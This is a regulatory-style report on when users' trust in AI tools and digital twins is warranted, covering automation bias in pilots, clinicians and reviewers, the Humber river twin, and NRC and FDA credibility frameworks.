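Even if the tool is right 95% of the time, the 32 unchecked outputs will contain 1.6 errors on average, with about an 81% chance of at least one. The reviewer may also count an unchecked output as a success because nothing has gone wrong yet. If she does that for all 32, her trust rises under the simple rule from 0.60 to above 0.99, well above what the tool's accuracy justifies.

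These figures are optimistic because reviewers miss some errors even in outputs they check. If the reviewer recognises only half of the errors, her chance of finding none in all 40 outputs rises from 13% to 36%. Errors may also cluster in certain kinds of application. A reviewer who mainly checks outputs for familiar cases, where checking is quick, could look at hundreds without discovering that the tool fails on unusual cases.

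An assessor who has seen no errors in a model's past outputs has a reason to check new ones even less. Lee and See describe this loop in operators, who may monitor automation less often when they trust it highly, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults.

### Learning without feedback

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people can judge a language model's reliability without being given the right answers. Students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a model the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time with some students and for the wrong answer every time with others. The researchers then counted how many students adopted its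 answer in the fifth.

In the first experiment, students learned the right answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, 95% of students with a helpful model adopted its answer, compared with 61% of those whose model had been wrong four times. In the second experiment, students received no feedback, and the figures were 90% and 89%.

Another experiment assigned feedback at random and ended with a question that each student had confidently answered correctly. On that question, the model argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, it persuaded 67% of students if it had been helpful before and 21% if it hadn't. Without feedback, it persuaded 38% if it had been helpful and 48% if it hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Trust was high from the start and fell only when students saw evidence of errors, although Jones and colleagues had expected students to be wary until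 the model proved reliable.

Reviewers have advantages that these students lacked. The students' own answers were no better than guesses, and the model's arguments were meant to persuade them. Knowledge seemed to offer some protection. In the first conversation, about a question students felt sure of, the model persuaded 57% of those who disagreed with it when it was wrong, compared with 84% when it was right.

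The finding about feedback is harder for a regulator to dismiss. Participants in the studies by Yu and colleagues and by Li and Steyvers got immediate feedback on every trial, and most of them learned. But a reviewer may not find out for years, or ever, that an accepted analysis was wrong. An agency could supply some of the missing feedback by having someone independently check a sample of outputs and send the results to everyone who uses the tool.

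### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people trust machines too little or too much. In 2015 Dietvorst and colleagues reported what they called algorithm aversion. As Yu and colleagues recount, people underused an automated aid even after seeing that it was more accurate than they were, and even with money at stake. In 2019 Logg and colleagues reported the opposite, algorithm appreciation, in which people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

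Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion in people who had watched the algorithm make mistakes, whereas Logg and colleagues' participants had no record of errors to judge it by. Appreciation was weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, rather than another person's. Professionals who regularly made forecasts also gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did, which made them less accurate.

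Older research on automation also suggests that self-confidence affects trust. Lee and See cite a study in which a car navigation aid's errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a city they knew well than in an unfamiliar one.

Both reactions could therefore occur in the same office. An experienced reviewer who has found a made-up precedent in the tool's output may refuse to use it even for searches it does well. A new colleague who has never seen it fail, and is less sure of her own judgment, may accept almost everything. A staff survey might show a reasonable average level of trust even though neither person's trust matched the tool's reliability.

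Language models may make people more likely to prefer a machine's advice to a person's. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, students followed a language model's advice 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65% of the time. The human advisers were other participants, and the model may have argued better than they did, so the experiment doesn't isolate attitudes to machines.

### Why people rely on tools they don't trust

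Nguyen, Cohen and colleagues (2024) note in *Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams* that recent meta-analyses challenge the assumed link between stated trust and reliance. For example, among Jones and colleagues' students who received no feedback, those with the unhelpful model rated it as wrong more often than those with the helpful model did, but followed it just as readily.

Workload is one reason people's reliance on a machine may not match their trust in it. Nguyen and colleagues point out that people with more work to do may accept more of a machine's suggestions without trusting it any more. Time pressure can also reduce reliance. Lee and See note that operators may trust an automated system and intend to use it but not have enough time to set it up.

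Because checking takes time, a reviewer may treat two outputs differently even if she trusts them equally. Suppose she believes the tool is right 95% of the time, and a check takes half an hour and would reveal any error. Checking saves time overall only if an undetected error would cause more than ten hours of work later, because 5% of ten hours is half an hour. She might reasonably check a pressure calculation but accept a summary of the site's history without checking it. But with a deadline on Friday, half an hour now may matter more to her than ten hours next year, especially if someone else would do that work.

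Accountability can lead reviewers to rely on a tool more or less than their trust in it would suggest. A reviewer who must sign and defend a finding may check a tool she trusts. But if her managers ask her to justify every override and never an acceptance, she is safer following a tool she distrusts. Lee and See discuss an experiment in which people could hand over a pump in a simulated pasteurisation plant to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another person. The same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases. People's trust was more closely related to their decision to delegate when they thought they were dealing with a machine. One explanation is that they felt solely responsible for what the machine did but shared responsibility with a human partner.

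Organisational priorities, as well as trust, affect how staff use a tool. Local managers in Poland's employment service discouraged advisers from overriding the algorithm, so advisers' acceptance of its categories didn't prove that they believed in them. Apak (2026), in *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Systems on Operator Trust and Workload*, observed pressure against using a tool in an exploratory study of three press-line operators at a car manufacturer. The operators were short of time and had production targets to meet, and they could react badly to warnings that interrupted their work, even when the warnings seemed correct. Such a small study illustrates the problem but can't show how common it is.

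The wording of an output can also change how much people rely on it without changing their general opinion of the tool. Malamas and Koutras found that participants were more likely to accept recommendations worded assertively, including some participants who had said they were sceptical.

Applicants and the public may trust an assessment more because a named reviewer signed it, even if she had time to check only eight of the tool's 40 outputs. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes strong evidence that people are more willing to accept the use of AI when a human is involved, but much weaker evidence that the human improves the results.

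## When does a digital twin deserve the trust its users place in it?

An engineer who uses a digital twin to monitor a pump can soon find out whether its forecasts are right. A reviewer may have to use a similar model to judge a plant that doesn't exist yet, and can't compare the forecasts with reality until years after the decision, if ever. A model can therefore deserve trust in one job and not in another. *Trustworthiness in Digital Twin Systems* (Lam, van Moorsel and Pourmirza, 2026) draws a similar distinction between what people can expect of any twin, such as secure and reliable operation, and what a particular setting demands, such as strict safety in healthcare.

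### From sensor to screen

Suppose a twin monitors a bearing in a cooling pump. The bearing is at 80°C, is warming by 1°C a week, and must not go above 90°C, so the plant has ten weeks to replace it. Errors can enter at every step between the bearing and the engineer's screen.

The first step is measurement. The temperature sensor has drifted and reads 77°C, which looks ordinary, so the engineer won't notice the error. An independent measurement might expose it. Speakers from the company Curtiss-Wright gave an example at the NRC's *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers* (2026). The oil in a bearing had warmed by about 20°F, although the plant's control system showed the oil pump as running. Staff checked and found that the pump had tripped without an alarm.

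Software then cleans and compresses the data. *Technical Assessment of the Application of Digital Twin and Prognostic Tools* (Chen, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), a study by Idaho National Laboratory and the NRC, reports that sensors produce more data than plants can keep. Many plants therefore store averages or extremes, which removes electrical noise but can also remove early signs of a fault. If the bearing heats up by 9°C for two minutes, the hourly average rises by only 0.3°C. The engineer can still find the peak in the raw data if the plant has kept it.

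The model itself may leave something out. This one assumes that the bearing warms at a steady rate, whereas a worn bearing may heat up faster and faster. An engineer who knows about bearings and reads the documentation could spot the assumption, but it doesn't appear on the screen.

Calibrating a twin, which is unrelated to calibrated trust, means adjusting the model until its outputs match measurements. If engineers calibrate the twin against the faulty sensor, it will reproduce the sensor's 3°C error. The twin and the sensor will then agree, which looks like evidence that both are right. Chen and colleagues note that such errors become part of a model during training, and that it is hard to work out how much each error affects the model's predictions.

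The twin now predicts that the bearing will reach 90°C in 13 weeks, but it will take only 10. If a new bearing takes 12 weeks to arrive, it will come two weeks too late. Nobody will see the error until the bearing overheats.

Finally, the display can make a prediction look more certain than it is. If the screen shows only "13 weeks", the engineer may wait before ordering, but a range of 9 to 17 weeks would be a reason to order now. Users can at least notice that a range is missing, and they can tell from a timestamp that the data are too old if they know how recent the data need to be. A twin of a reactor core may need new data within a fraction of a second, while weeks or months may be enough for a concrete structure, according to *Regulatory Considerations for Nuclear Energy Applications of Digital Twin Technologies* (Yadav, Wells and colleagues, 2022).

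Users are therefore most likely to notice the errors that enter last, and calibration can completely hide those that enter early.

### What verification and validation establish

Verification checks that software solves its equations correctly. If a programmer mixes up Celsius and Fahrenheit, the model fails verification even if its physics is good. Validation checks whether the equations describe the real system well enough for a stated purpose, by comparing the model's outputs with measurements not used to calibrate it. Uncertainty quantification estimates how far off a prediction could be and which sources of error matter most.

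A model's domain of validity is the range of conditions in which someone has shown it to be accurate enough for a stated purpose. Outside that range, the model will still produce answers that look the same as any others. Chen and colleagues warn that test cases may not fully represent the conditions in which a plant will use a twin, and so give only a partial idea of how well it will perform.

At the NRC's meeting, the company Metroscope described a case that shows why the range of conditions a model covers matters. Its model of a power plant in steady operation detected an unexpected loss of 6 megawatts after a start-up and traced the loss to a leaking drain, but couldn't identify the valve. A separate model of start-ups found three drain valves that had stayed open. Metroscope advertises 90% reliability for its diagnoses of steam cycles. Even if that figure is right, it isn't evidence of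 how well the software would diagnose a reactor's cooling system.

Whether a twin deserves trust also depends on what it is used for. Yadav and colleagues point out that planning a pump's maintenance and controlling the same pump may require twins with different data and different models. A forecast that is wrong by a day could be good enough for ordering parts but useless for deciding when to switch the pump off.

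A twin is also harder to validate than a fixed simulation because it keeps changing. If its owner recalibrates it every month, a comparison with measurements in May may not apply to the version in use in November.

### Equipment that nobody has built

Regulators often have to assess what will happen after a company builds something. According to Kochunas and Huan (2021), in *Digital Twin Concepts with Uncertainty for Nuclear Power Applications*, a digital twin exists only as long as its physical asset does. Strictly speaking, a proposed plant can't have a twin, although the river it would use for cooling can. Even if the river's twin has an excellent record, it may be wrong about the plant's effects.

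Suppose a model has matched a river's temperature to within 0.3°C for ten years. At low flow, the river carries 30 cubic metres a second. A proposed plant would take 2 cubic metres a second and return them 10°C warmer. If the warm water mixes with the whole river, the river warms by about 0.7°C (2 × 10 ÷ 30). If it stays near one bank and mixes with only a fifth of the flow, that part warms by 3.3°C (2 × 10 ÷ 6).

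Ten years of data can't show which figure is right, because there was no warm water to mix during those years. Both versions of the model fit the past equally well, but their predictions on the reviewer's question differ by a factor of five. To choose between them, the reviewer needs other evidence, such as measurements from a similar plant on a similar river or an experiment that tracks dye through the water. Someone then has to argue that the comparison is close enough.

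The same difficulty could arise with the heat pipes that Chen and colleagues discuss, which would carry heat out of the cores of planned nuclear microreactors. Researchers have recorded temperatures along a 280 mm test block while heating it repeatedly. Even if a model matched those temperatures closely, that would be weak evidence that it would be accurate for a pipe that had corroded inside after years in a reactor.

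Reviewers rarely get feedback that could correct their trust in such predictions. If they approve a plant, the measurements may go to a different office, and the finished plant may differ from the design in the application. If they refuse, nobody builds the plant, so nobody finds out if the prediction was too pessimistic. A regulator could record the predictions for each plant it approves and compare them with measurements after start-up. Over dozens of projects, reviewers would learn which kinds of prediction tend to fail.

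### The Humber twin

The Environment Agency in England tried to build a twin for this kind of question. Companies want to capture carbon and produce hydrogen around the Humber Estuary, and both processes need water. The agency estimates in a factsheet that the industrial cluster will need an extra 181 million litres a day by 2050, although there is no new water to take on the south bank. The agency usually considers such projects site by site, so it can miss their combined effect on the rivers.

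In late 2022 the agency won a government grant of £271,975 for an eight-month project. *Projects selected for the Regulators' Pioneer Fund (2022)* said the project would provide a new ability to "see the future" and shape it. The agency described the result a year later in *Digital twin of an industrial cluster* (2023).

It had meant to model the whole estuary, but it lacked data and couldn't model the tides in the time available. It dropped a group of sites at Immingham and chose two places upstream, Keadby on the River Trent and the area near Drax on the River Ouse, so the "Humber twin" doesn't include the estuary itself. It also limited the model to river flow and water temperature.

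Even for this smaller area, the developers had to make do with substitutes:

- Some environmental records had only monthly or annual figures, so the developers extrapolated from them to create what the agency calls a notional data set.
- No projections of river temperature were ready in time. The developers used projections of air temperature and converted them with a straight-line formula based on a small sample of water measurements.
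- Little information existed about the planned low-carbon plants, so cooling-water permits for existing local industry took their place.
- Software imitated the river sensors that would supply live data.

DSIT's *Regulators' Pioneer Fund (RPF3) Evaluation* (2024), which drew on interviews with the project's staff and partners, adds that some of the agency's sampling sites had closed and that some climate projections had only one or two values a year. As a result, parts of the model were more up to date than others. By the NRC's definition, the model wasn't a digital twin, because no live data from the rivers kept it up to date.

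Users could choose a location, a climate projection and up to four industrial units, and count how often the river would cross a limit. One limit was the hands-off flow, the level below which companies must stop taking water. For 2024, the model predicted that the Trent would reach this limit three times with no industry or one unit, and four times with two or more. In a separate simulation with the highest temperature projection, the river crossed a limit for fish such as salmon twice with four units, and never with three or fewer.

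That result illustrates why the agency built the model, since a reviewer who examined each of the four units alone would have found no breach. It doesn't show that the same would happen in the real river, and the agency reported no comparison between the model's water temperatures and measured ones. Records of what happened in 2024 couldn't settle the matter either, because a climate projection represents plausible conditions and doesn't forecast the weather in a particular year.

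The agency also simulated four units over longer periods and counted how often the river crossed each limit:

| Period | Hands-off flow, minimum projection | Hands-off flow, median projection | Lamprey limit (21°C) | Cooling-water limit (23°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030–35 | 58 | 28 | 21 | 17 |
| 2035–40 | 61 | 30 | 25 | 19 |
| 2065–70 | 60 | 32 | 25 | 26 |
| 2070–75 | 57 | 35 | 31 | 29 |
| 2075–80 | 60 | 34 | 31 | 30 |

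The agency concluded that the environment would become more restrictive over the coming decades. The temperature columns and the median flow support this, but the minimum-flow column hardly changes. In the row for 2065–70, the river passes 23°C more often than 21°C, which is odd because water above 23°C is also above 21°C. The two columns therefore can't both be counts of months from the same series of temperatures. The agency may have counted separate episodes or measured the two temperatures at different points, but it doesn't explain the difference in its report. A reviewer should ask about it before relying on either column.

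The formula that converts air temperature to water temperature is another weak point. The developers based it on recent measurements and applied it to conditions as late as 2080, well outside what they could check. Rivers tend to warm less than the air in extreme heat because evaporation cools them, so a linear formula may give temperatures that are too high. But monthly figures hide short hot spells, which could lead the model to miss breaches, and nobody can tell from the output which error is larger.

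The agency stated that the model couldn't be used for regulatory decisions or to design projects, and it listed what was missing, including groundwater and a model of how the water moves. The project did establish that the software could combine the data, apply the limits and display the results. The agency also learned where better monitoring, such as a water temperature sensor, would help. When the researchers interviewed the staff in 2024, it was still unclear who would pay for further work.

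Other people's descriptions were less careful. The evaluation published by DSIT, the government department that ran the fund, repeats the warning about regulatory decisions but also claims the model can monitor how carbon capture affects water quality in the Humber region, even though the model had no data from carbon capture plants and no real sensors. Money left over from the reduced scope paid for a two-minute video of the 3D display, which the project's leaders found helpful for illustrating the work. Viewers of such a video can't tell whether it shows measured or notional data, because the animated river looks the same either way.

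The agency also saw an advantage in letting users rerun the model until they found a favourable scenario. This is a sensible way to explore designs, but it creates a risk if an applicant submits only the design that passes, because of the many designs tested, that may be the one the model's errors happen to favour most. A reviewer should therefore ask how many designs the applicant tried.

Energy companies have had similar trouble with data. Innovation Launchpad (2026) summarises Sheffield research that found early digital-twin pilots in the UK energy sector raised high expectations. Practitioners then struggled to get and share data across organisations, and turned from building sophisticated models to building the data-sharing systems those models need.

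### A prediction that crosses the permit limit

Even a well-validated model may not give a reviewer a clear answer. Suppose a company wants to discharge cooling water into a river with a temperature limit of 21°C. The model predicts a river temperature of 20.4°C in the hottest week of the year, including 1.4°C from the plant. A screen that compares only the prediction with the limit would show a pass.

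The modellers have estimated the typical size of three errors, expressed as standard deviations: 0.5°C from converting air temperature to water temperature, 0.4°C from the way the water mixes and 0.3°C from the plant's heat output. If the errors are independent, the combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(0.5² + 0.4² + 0.3²) = √0.50 ≈ 0.71°C

If the errors also follow a bell curve, there is a 95% chance that the true temperature lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the prediction, between 19.0°C and 21.8°C. The limit falls inside that range, 0.6°C or 0.85 standard deviations above the prediction, so there is a 20% chance of a breach.

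The regulator needs to know what kind of uncertainty produced the 20% before deciding whether it is acceptable. If it all came from weather that varied independently from year to year, the chance of at least one breach in five years would be 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). If it all came from a fixed error in the model, there would be a 20% chance that breaches happen every year and an 80% chance that they never happen. A single summer of measurements would reveal a fixed error, so the regulator could approve the plant on condition that it monitors the river and cuts its output if necessary. If the weather were the main source, one summer without a breach would be only weak evidence that later summers would be safe.

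The regulator could also require a wider margin. For the chance of a breach to fall to 5%, the plant would have to release roughly 40% less heat, lowering the predicted temperature to about 19.8°C. Better data would be cheaper but might not be enough. If a thermometer in the river cut the conversion error from 0.5°C to 0.2°C and the prediction stayed the same, the chance of a breach would still be 13%.

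The band includes only the errors that someone thought to estimate. If the model ignores groundwater, as the Humber model did, the true uncertainty is larger and the 20% is unreliable. A reviewer should therefore ask which errors a band includes, as well as how wide it is.

### What users think of digital twins

Some engineers appear to trust digital twins more than they should. In the Centre for People-Led Digitalisation's *Trust me, I'm a twin* (2025), a University of Bath study of the automotive, aerospace and marine sectors, participants reported high trust even in applications that aren't yet feasible. This trust can't come from seeing those applications work, so it probably reflects what people have heard about twins in general. The centre advises organisations to explain what a twin can do and how its developers built and validated it.

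The evidence probably comes from a 10- to 15-minute online survey described in Stead's *Trust in Digital Twins Survey, Bath Uni*. Stead invited responses by the end of January 2025 from people who worked with twins, worked in areas that could use them or managed their introduction. People with a favourable view of twins may have been more willing to take part, and a survey of this kind measures trust, not reliance. The finding gives reason for concern about overtrust but doesn't show how common it is.

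Research at the Technical University of Munich, done with the technology company Siemens, started from the opposite concern, that companies were slow to adopt digital twins because people didn't trust them. For *A Digital Twin Trust Framework for Industrial Application*, Trauer, Schweigert-Recksiek and colleagues (2022) listed 41 possible experts, invited 17 and interviewed the ten who accepted, for about an hour each, between July and September 2021. The ten came from nine companies, and most had doubted digital twins at some point.

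These results are compatible. The Munich interviewees had all developed or used twins and had the chance to see them fail, while the Bath participants were also judging applications that nobody has used. But ten experts from the researchers' own network are too few to show how experience affects trust.

From the interviews and earlier research, Trauer and colleagues drew up seven recommendations for suppliers of twins:

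1. explain the twin;
2. create a common incentive;
3. take one step at a time;
4. protect intellectual property and IT security;
5. prove the twin's quality;
6. provide a uniform environment;
7. document it thoroughly.

Proof of quality and thorough documentation would help a reviewer decide how far to trust a twin. A common incentive might persuade companies to share data, but it could also increase trust in a twin without improving its predictions. Trauer and colleagues warn about overtrust, giving the example of an engineer who accepts a twin's optimised design without checking the assumptions and data behind it, and ends up with a product that fails. They also found that users are often interested only in the results and not in how the twin works, which makes such mistakes more likely.

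The checks organisations do make may not be the ones a regulator needs. In the Alan Turing Institute's *Analysis of Survey Results*, people who worked on assuring digital twins focused on technical and economic performance. A twin could do well on both and still predict poorly whether a discharge will harm fish.

Realistic images may also affect trust. In *Context-Based Interface Prototyping* (2024), people compared depictions of a vehicle in the real world with a computer-generated version in virtual reality. Six participants linked their higher trust in the real-world versions to more realistic driving, and six mentioned having seen that the vehicle could operate safely in the real world. The second reason is sensible because a recording of a real vehicle is evidence that it works. A realistic animation of a river in 2080 might produce similar trust without providing any evidence about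 the river.

One participant trusted the situation more in the real-world version but felt no differently about the car. *Vistrust* (2023), a framework for studying trust in charts and other visualisations, similarly distinguishes trust in a picture from trust in the data behind it. A reviewer could find the Humber model's graphs clear and well made but doubt the temperatures they show. If a survey's only question were whether the reviewer trusted the twin, the answer would not show this difference.

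Less research examines whether a twin's appearance changes how people use its predictions. *Investigating the Effect of Prior Exposure and Fidelity on Quality and Realism* (2025) varied how detailed a virtual-reality twin was and whether people had already seen the real object. It measured how realistic and good the twin seemed, not whether people believed its predictions. None of these studies tested whether a live data feed or a visible uncertainty band makes reviewers more careful.

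### How regulators judge credibility for a stated use

Regulators can't examine every model in equal depth, so some have begun to match their scrutiny to what could go wrong. At the NRC's May 2026 meeting, Iyengar, who heads a branch of its research office, presented a graded approach for models that monitor equipment. It has four factors:

- how important the equipment is to safety;
- whether the model describes the equipment's condition, diagnoses a fault or predicts one;
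- what would happen if the model malfunctioned or led someone to take the wrong action;
- whether the method is proven or new.

A screen that displays the temperature of an office ventilation fan would get little scrutiny under this approach. A new machine-learning model that predicts when a reactor coolant pump will fail would get much more, especially if the plant's operator wanted to use it to postpone maintenance.

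The approach comes from an exploratory NRC report of February 2026. *Advancing IST with Digital Twins and Condition Monitoring* (Torres Davis, 2025) explains that NRC staff are still working out how twins would fit the existing rules on testing pumps and valves. Under those rules, plants test this equipment periodically, whereas a twin could monitor it continuously.

Yadav and colleagues suggest that an applicant could one day give NRC staff access to a twin instead of sending a lengthy paper report. Reviewers could then explore cases that the applicant hadn't thought to include. But if the twin kept updating, the evidence might change during the review, so the regulator would need to keep a fixed copy of the version it used for its decision. Yadav and colleagues also describe twins as a source of information that is "trusted, timely, on-demand, correct, and complete". That is a goal for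 developers, and a reviewer shouldn't assume that any particular twin has reached it.

The FDA set out a more detailed method for medical devices in final guidance in November 2023. A company first states the question it wants to answer and the model's context of use, which is the exact role the model will play in answering it. The company then assesses the model's risk based on how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence, and how much harm a wrong decision could do. Higher-risk models should have stronger evidence of credibility.

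For example, a company might use a model to predict whether a new stent, a tube that holds an artery open, will crack. If the company also bends hundreds of real stents in a laboratory until they break, the decision depends less on the model. The same model needs much stronger support if it replaces those tests. The NRC's four factors don't include the amount of other evidence, although it would matter just as much for a pump.

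The FDA also keeps calibration evidence separate from validation evidence, so a company can't present a good fit to its tuning data as proof that its model predicts well. The company also has to explain why its validation tests are relevant to the intended use. For the plant on the river, the applicant would have to explain why ten years of data without a warm discharge should count as evidence about one. The applicant would have no good answer, and the reviewer would know to ask for other evidence before looking at any predictions.

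The guidance covers models based on physics or biological mechanisms and excludes those that only learn patterns from data. In January 2025, the FDA proposed a similar risk-based method in draft guidance on AI that supports decisions about drugs. Many twins combine mechanistic and learned models, such as equations for water flow through a pump and machine learning for the wear on its bearings. A reviewer who judged only the equations could miss an error in the learned part, so the evidence has to cover the combined output users see.

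How much trust the Humber model deserves depends on its stated use. An official could reasonably use it to decide where to install the next temperature sensor, because a wrong answer would waste the cost of one sensor. If the agency used it to decide how much heat four plants could release, a wrong answer could kill fish or block a sound project, so the model would need validation that nobody has yet done.

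## Why do experts accept wrong advice, and what reduces it?

An engineer who knows a digital twin's weaknesses may still accept a wrong forecast from it. Experts in several fields have followed bad advice from software even when the evidence against it was easy to find. This tendency, called automation bias, leads to two kinds of error.

An error of omission happens when a person misses something because the tool didn't flag it. Suppose an application for a power uprate leaves out the analysis of one kind of pipe break. The reviewer's tool lists missing items but omits this one, so the reviewer never asks for it.

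An error of commission happens when a person follows a wrong output without checking it, or despite evidence against it. Suppose the tool reports that the NRC approved the applicant's method at another plant in 2014, and the reviewer accepts the method for that reason without reading the approval. The reviewer could have opened it with one click and seen that it covers a different type of fuel.

A reviewer can avoid an error of commission just by checking a claim on the screen. Avoiding an error of omission is harder because the reviewer has to look for something the screen doesn't show, and most known remedies don't help much with that.

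### Cockpit simulations

Psychologists did much of the early research with simulated flying tasks. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students watched gauges and a map while keeping an aircraft on target. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges were always accurate.

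Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.2. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, though they could have caught the mistakes by glancing at the gauges or the map. But they gave more correct responses overall, about 89 out of 100 compared with 84, so an organisation that looked only at the total would not have noticed the problem.

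The students followed the aid even though, on average, they underestimated it. They thought that it announced about 81% of events, but it announced 94%. Those who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility tended to make more errors of both kinds.

Skitka then asked whether people see the contrary evidence and discount it or never look at it. In one study, 61 students imagined supervising a nuclear plant where the computer and the gauges disagreed about whether the reactor was overheating. They read both results side by side, along with how reliable each source was, and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people who follow a wrong instruction have usually failed to check it. The students made their choices on paper, so the study shows how people weigh evidence they have already been given.

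Professional pilots made the same errors. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of aircraft with computerised displays in simulated flights. According to Stein, pilots in this research programme had said that they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but did so in the simulator. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. A reviewer who honestly reports having checked a finding may be similarly mistaken.

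Adding a second person did not reduce errors in a study that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000, where 48 pairs made both kinds of error as often as 48 students working alone. This appears to be the evidence for Stein's warning that teams offer little protection. But each pair shared one screen and one aid, and the co-pilot was also doing multiplication problems. The result is therefore weak evidence about a second reviewer who works separately, using the original documents.

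### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the American Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. In both cases the crew acted on the system's automated classification of the aircraft as a threat.

Stein blames unwarranted trust in these classifications, drawing on a 2017 analysis by J. K. Hawley. Hawley traced the problem partly to the crews' training, which had put too little emphasis on checking the classifications independently. He also traced it to how the army had developed the system and to the army's organisational culture. Stein calls the oversight nominal because people were in charge of the decision but did not really examine it.

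Patriot crews had far less time than a regulator's reviewers, so the case is poor evidence of how often reviewers would make such errors. It is more useful as a warning that an agency could teach its staff to operate a tool and give them the authority to overrule it without teaching them how to tell when it is wrong.

### Clinicians with a biased AI

Medicine has the largest body of controlled experiments. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

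Two cases without AI established how accurate the clinicians were on their own, which was 73.0%. Six more cases came with an AI model's predictions. In three of these, the researchers used a standard model, and in the other three they used one with a deliberate, systematic bias. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations, which were images showing the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. Accuracy changed by the following number of percentage points:

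| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, clinicians who saw explanations did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the difference could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so a modest benefit remains possible.

University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* gives the example of a model that used low bone density, which had nothing to do with the diagnosis. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice such faults from the explanations and stop relying on the predictions. The study was an online survey with fairly young participants, and specialists in reading X-rays might have understood the images better.

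On these figures, AI advice without explanations would improve average accuracy as long as the bias affected fewer than about one case in five (2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3) ≈ 20%). A tool in normal use might fail much less often than that, but patients in the affected cases would still be worse off than if their doctors had had no AI. In regulatory review, the affected cases could be the unusual designs that need the best judgment.

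Experience only partly protects experts from accepting wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the product credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists were accurate 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong, while inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

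People also defer to wrong advice from other people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Inaccurate advice made doctors less accurate whichever label it had. A senior colleague's draft might therefore mislead a reviewer just as a chatbot's would.

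Some studies report much lower rates. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate. They changed a correct judgment to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (7%) and corrected a wrong one in 29. Stein cites a range of 6% to 11% from earlier research. These rates are lower partly because they include all the cases in which the advice was right, so they can't be compared directly with the fall in the mammogram study. Time pressure didn't change the 7% rate but made the resulting errors larger.

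### Trials with language models

Language models can produce fluent arguments for a wrong answer, and training doctors to be critical of them doesn't seem to be enough to keep doctors from accepting wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the physicians.

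Blinded assessors scored physicians' reasoning at an average of 84.9% when the recommendations they received were error-free, and 73.3% when some contained errors. The difference was 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If all the harm occurred in the three cases with errors, accuracy in those cases fell by about 28 points. The recommendations were optional, but about 70% of participants used them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

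Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how physicians responded to errors that a model had made by itself. They asked 46 physicians, most of them experienced in dermatology, to answer 16 questions each. After each answer, the physicians saw the answer chosen by CORA and could change their own. CORA is an assistant that cites passages from medical guidelines and a textbook. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, although some of the gain may have come from thinking again. Physicians gave up the right answer in 17 of the 48 decisions where they were right at first and CORA was wrong.

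Evidence from real consultations is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help with notes by those who didn't, and a classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, so the physicians probably weren't copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. However, the comparison doesn't show how they would have responded to a wrong assessment.

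Newer models make fewer mistakes than the ones in these trials, but people won't necessarily catch a larger share of the mistakes that remain. In-Mind notes that as AI systems become more advanced, people find it harder to tell accurate outputs from inaccurate ones.

### Judging before seeing the output

Stein recommends that nuclear regulators limit automation bias by verifying outputs independently, showing their uncertainty, linking them to evidence and naming who is responsible. The experiments on these remedies tested clinicians, pilots and students, so the evidence for them comes from outside nuclear regulation.

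A reviewer who decides before seeing the tool's answer can compare the two and look more closely where they disagree. Deciding first also counters what Stein calls hypothesis narrowing, in which people stop looking for other explanations once a tool has suggested one. To catch errors of omission, the reviewer would have to list missing items before opening the tool's list, because answering only the tool's questions won't reveal the ones it left out.

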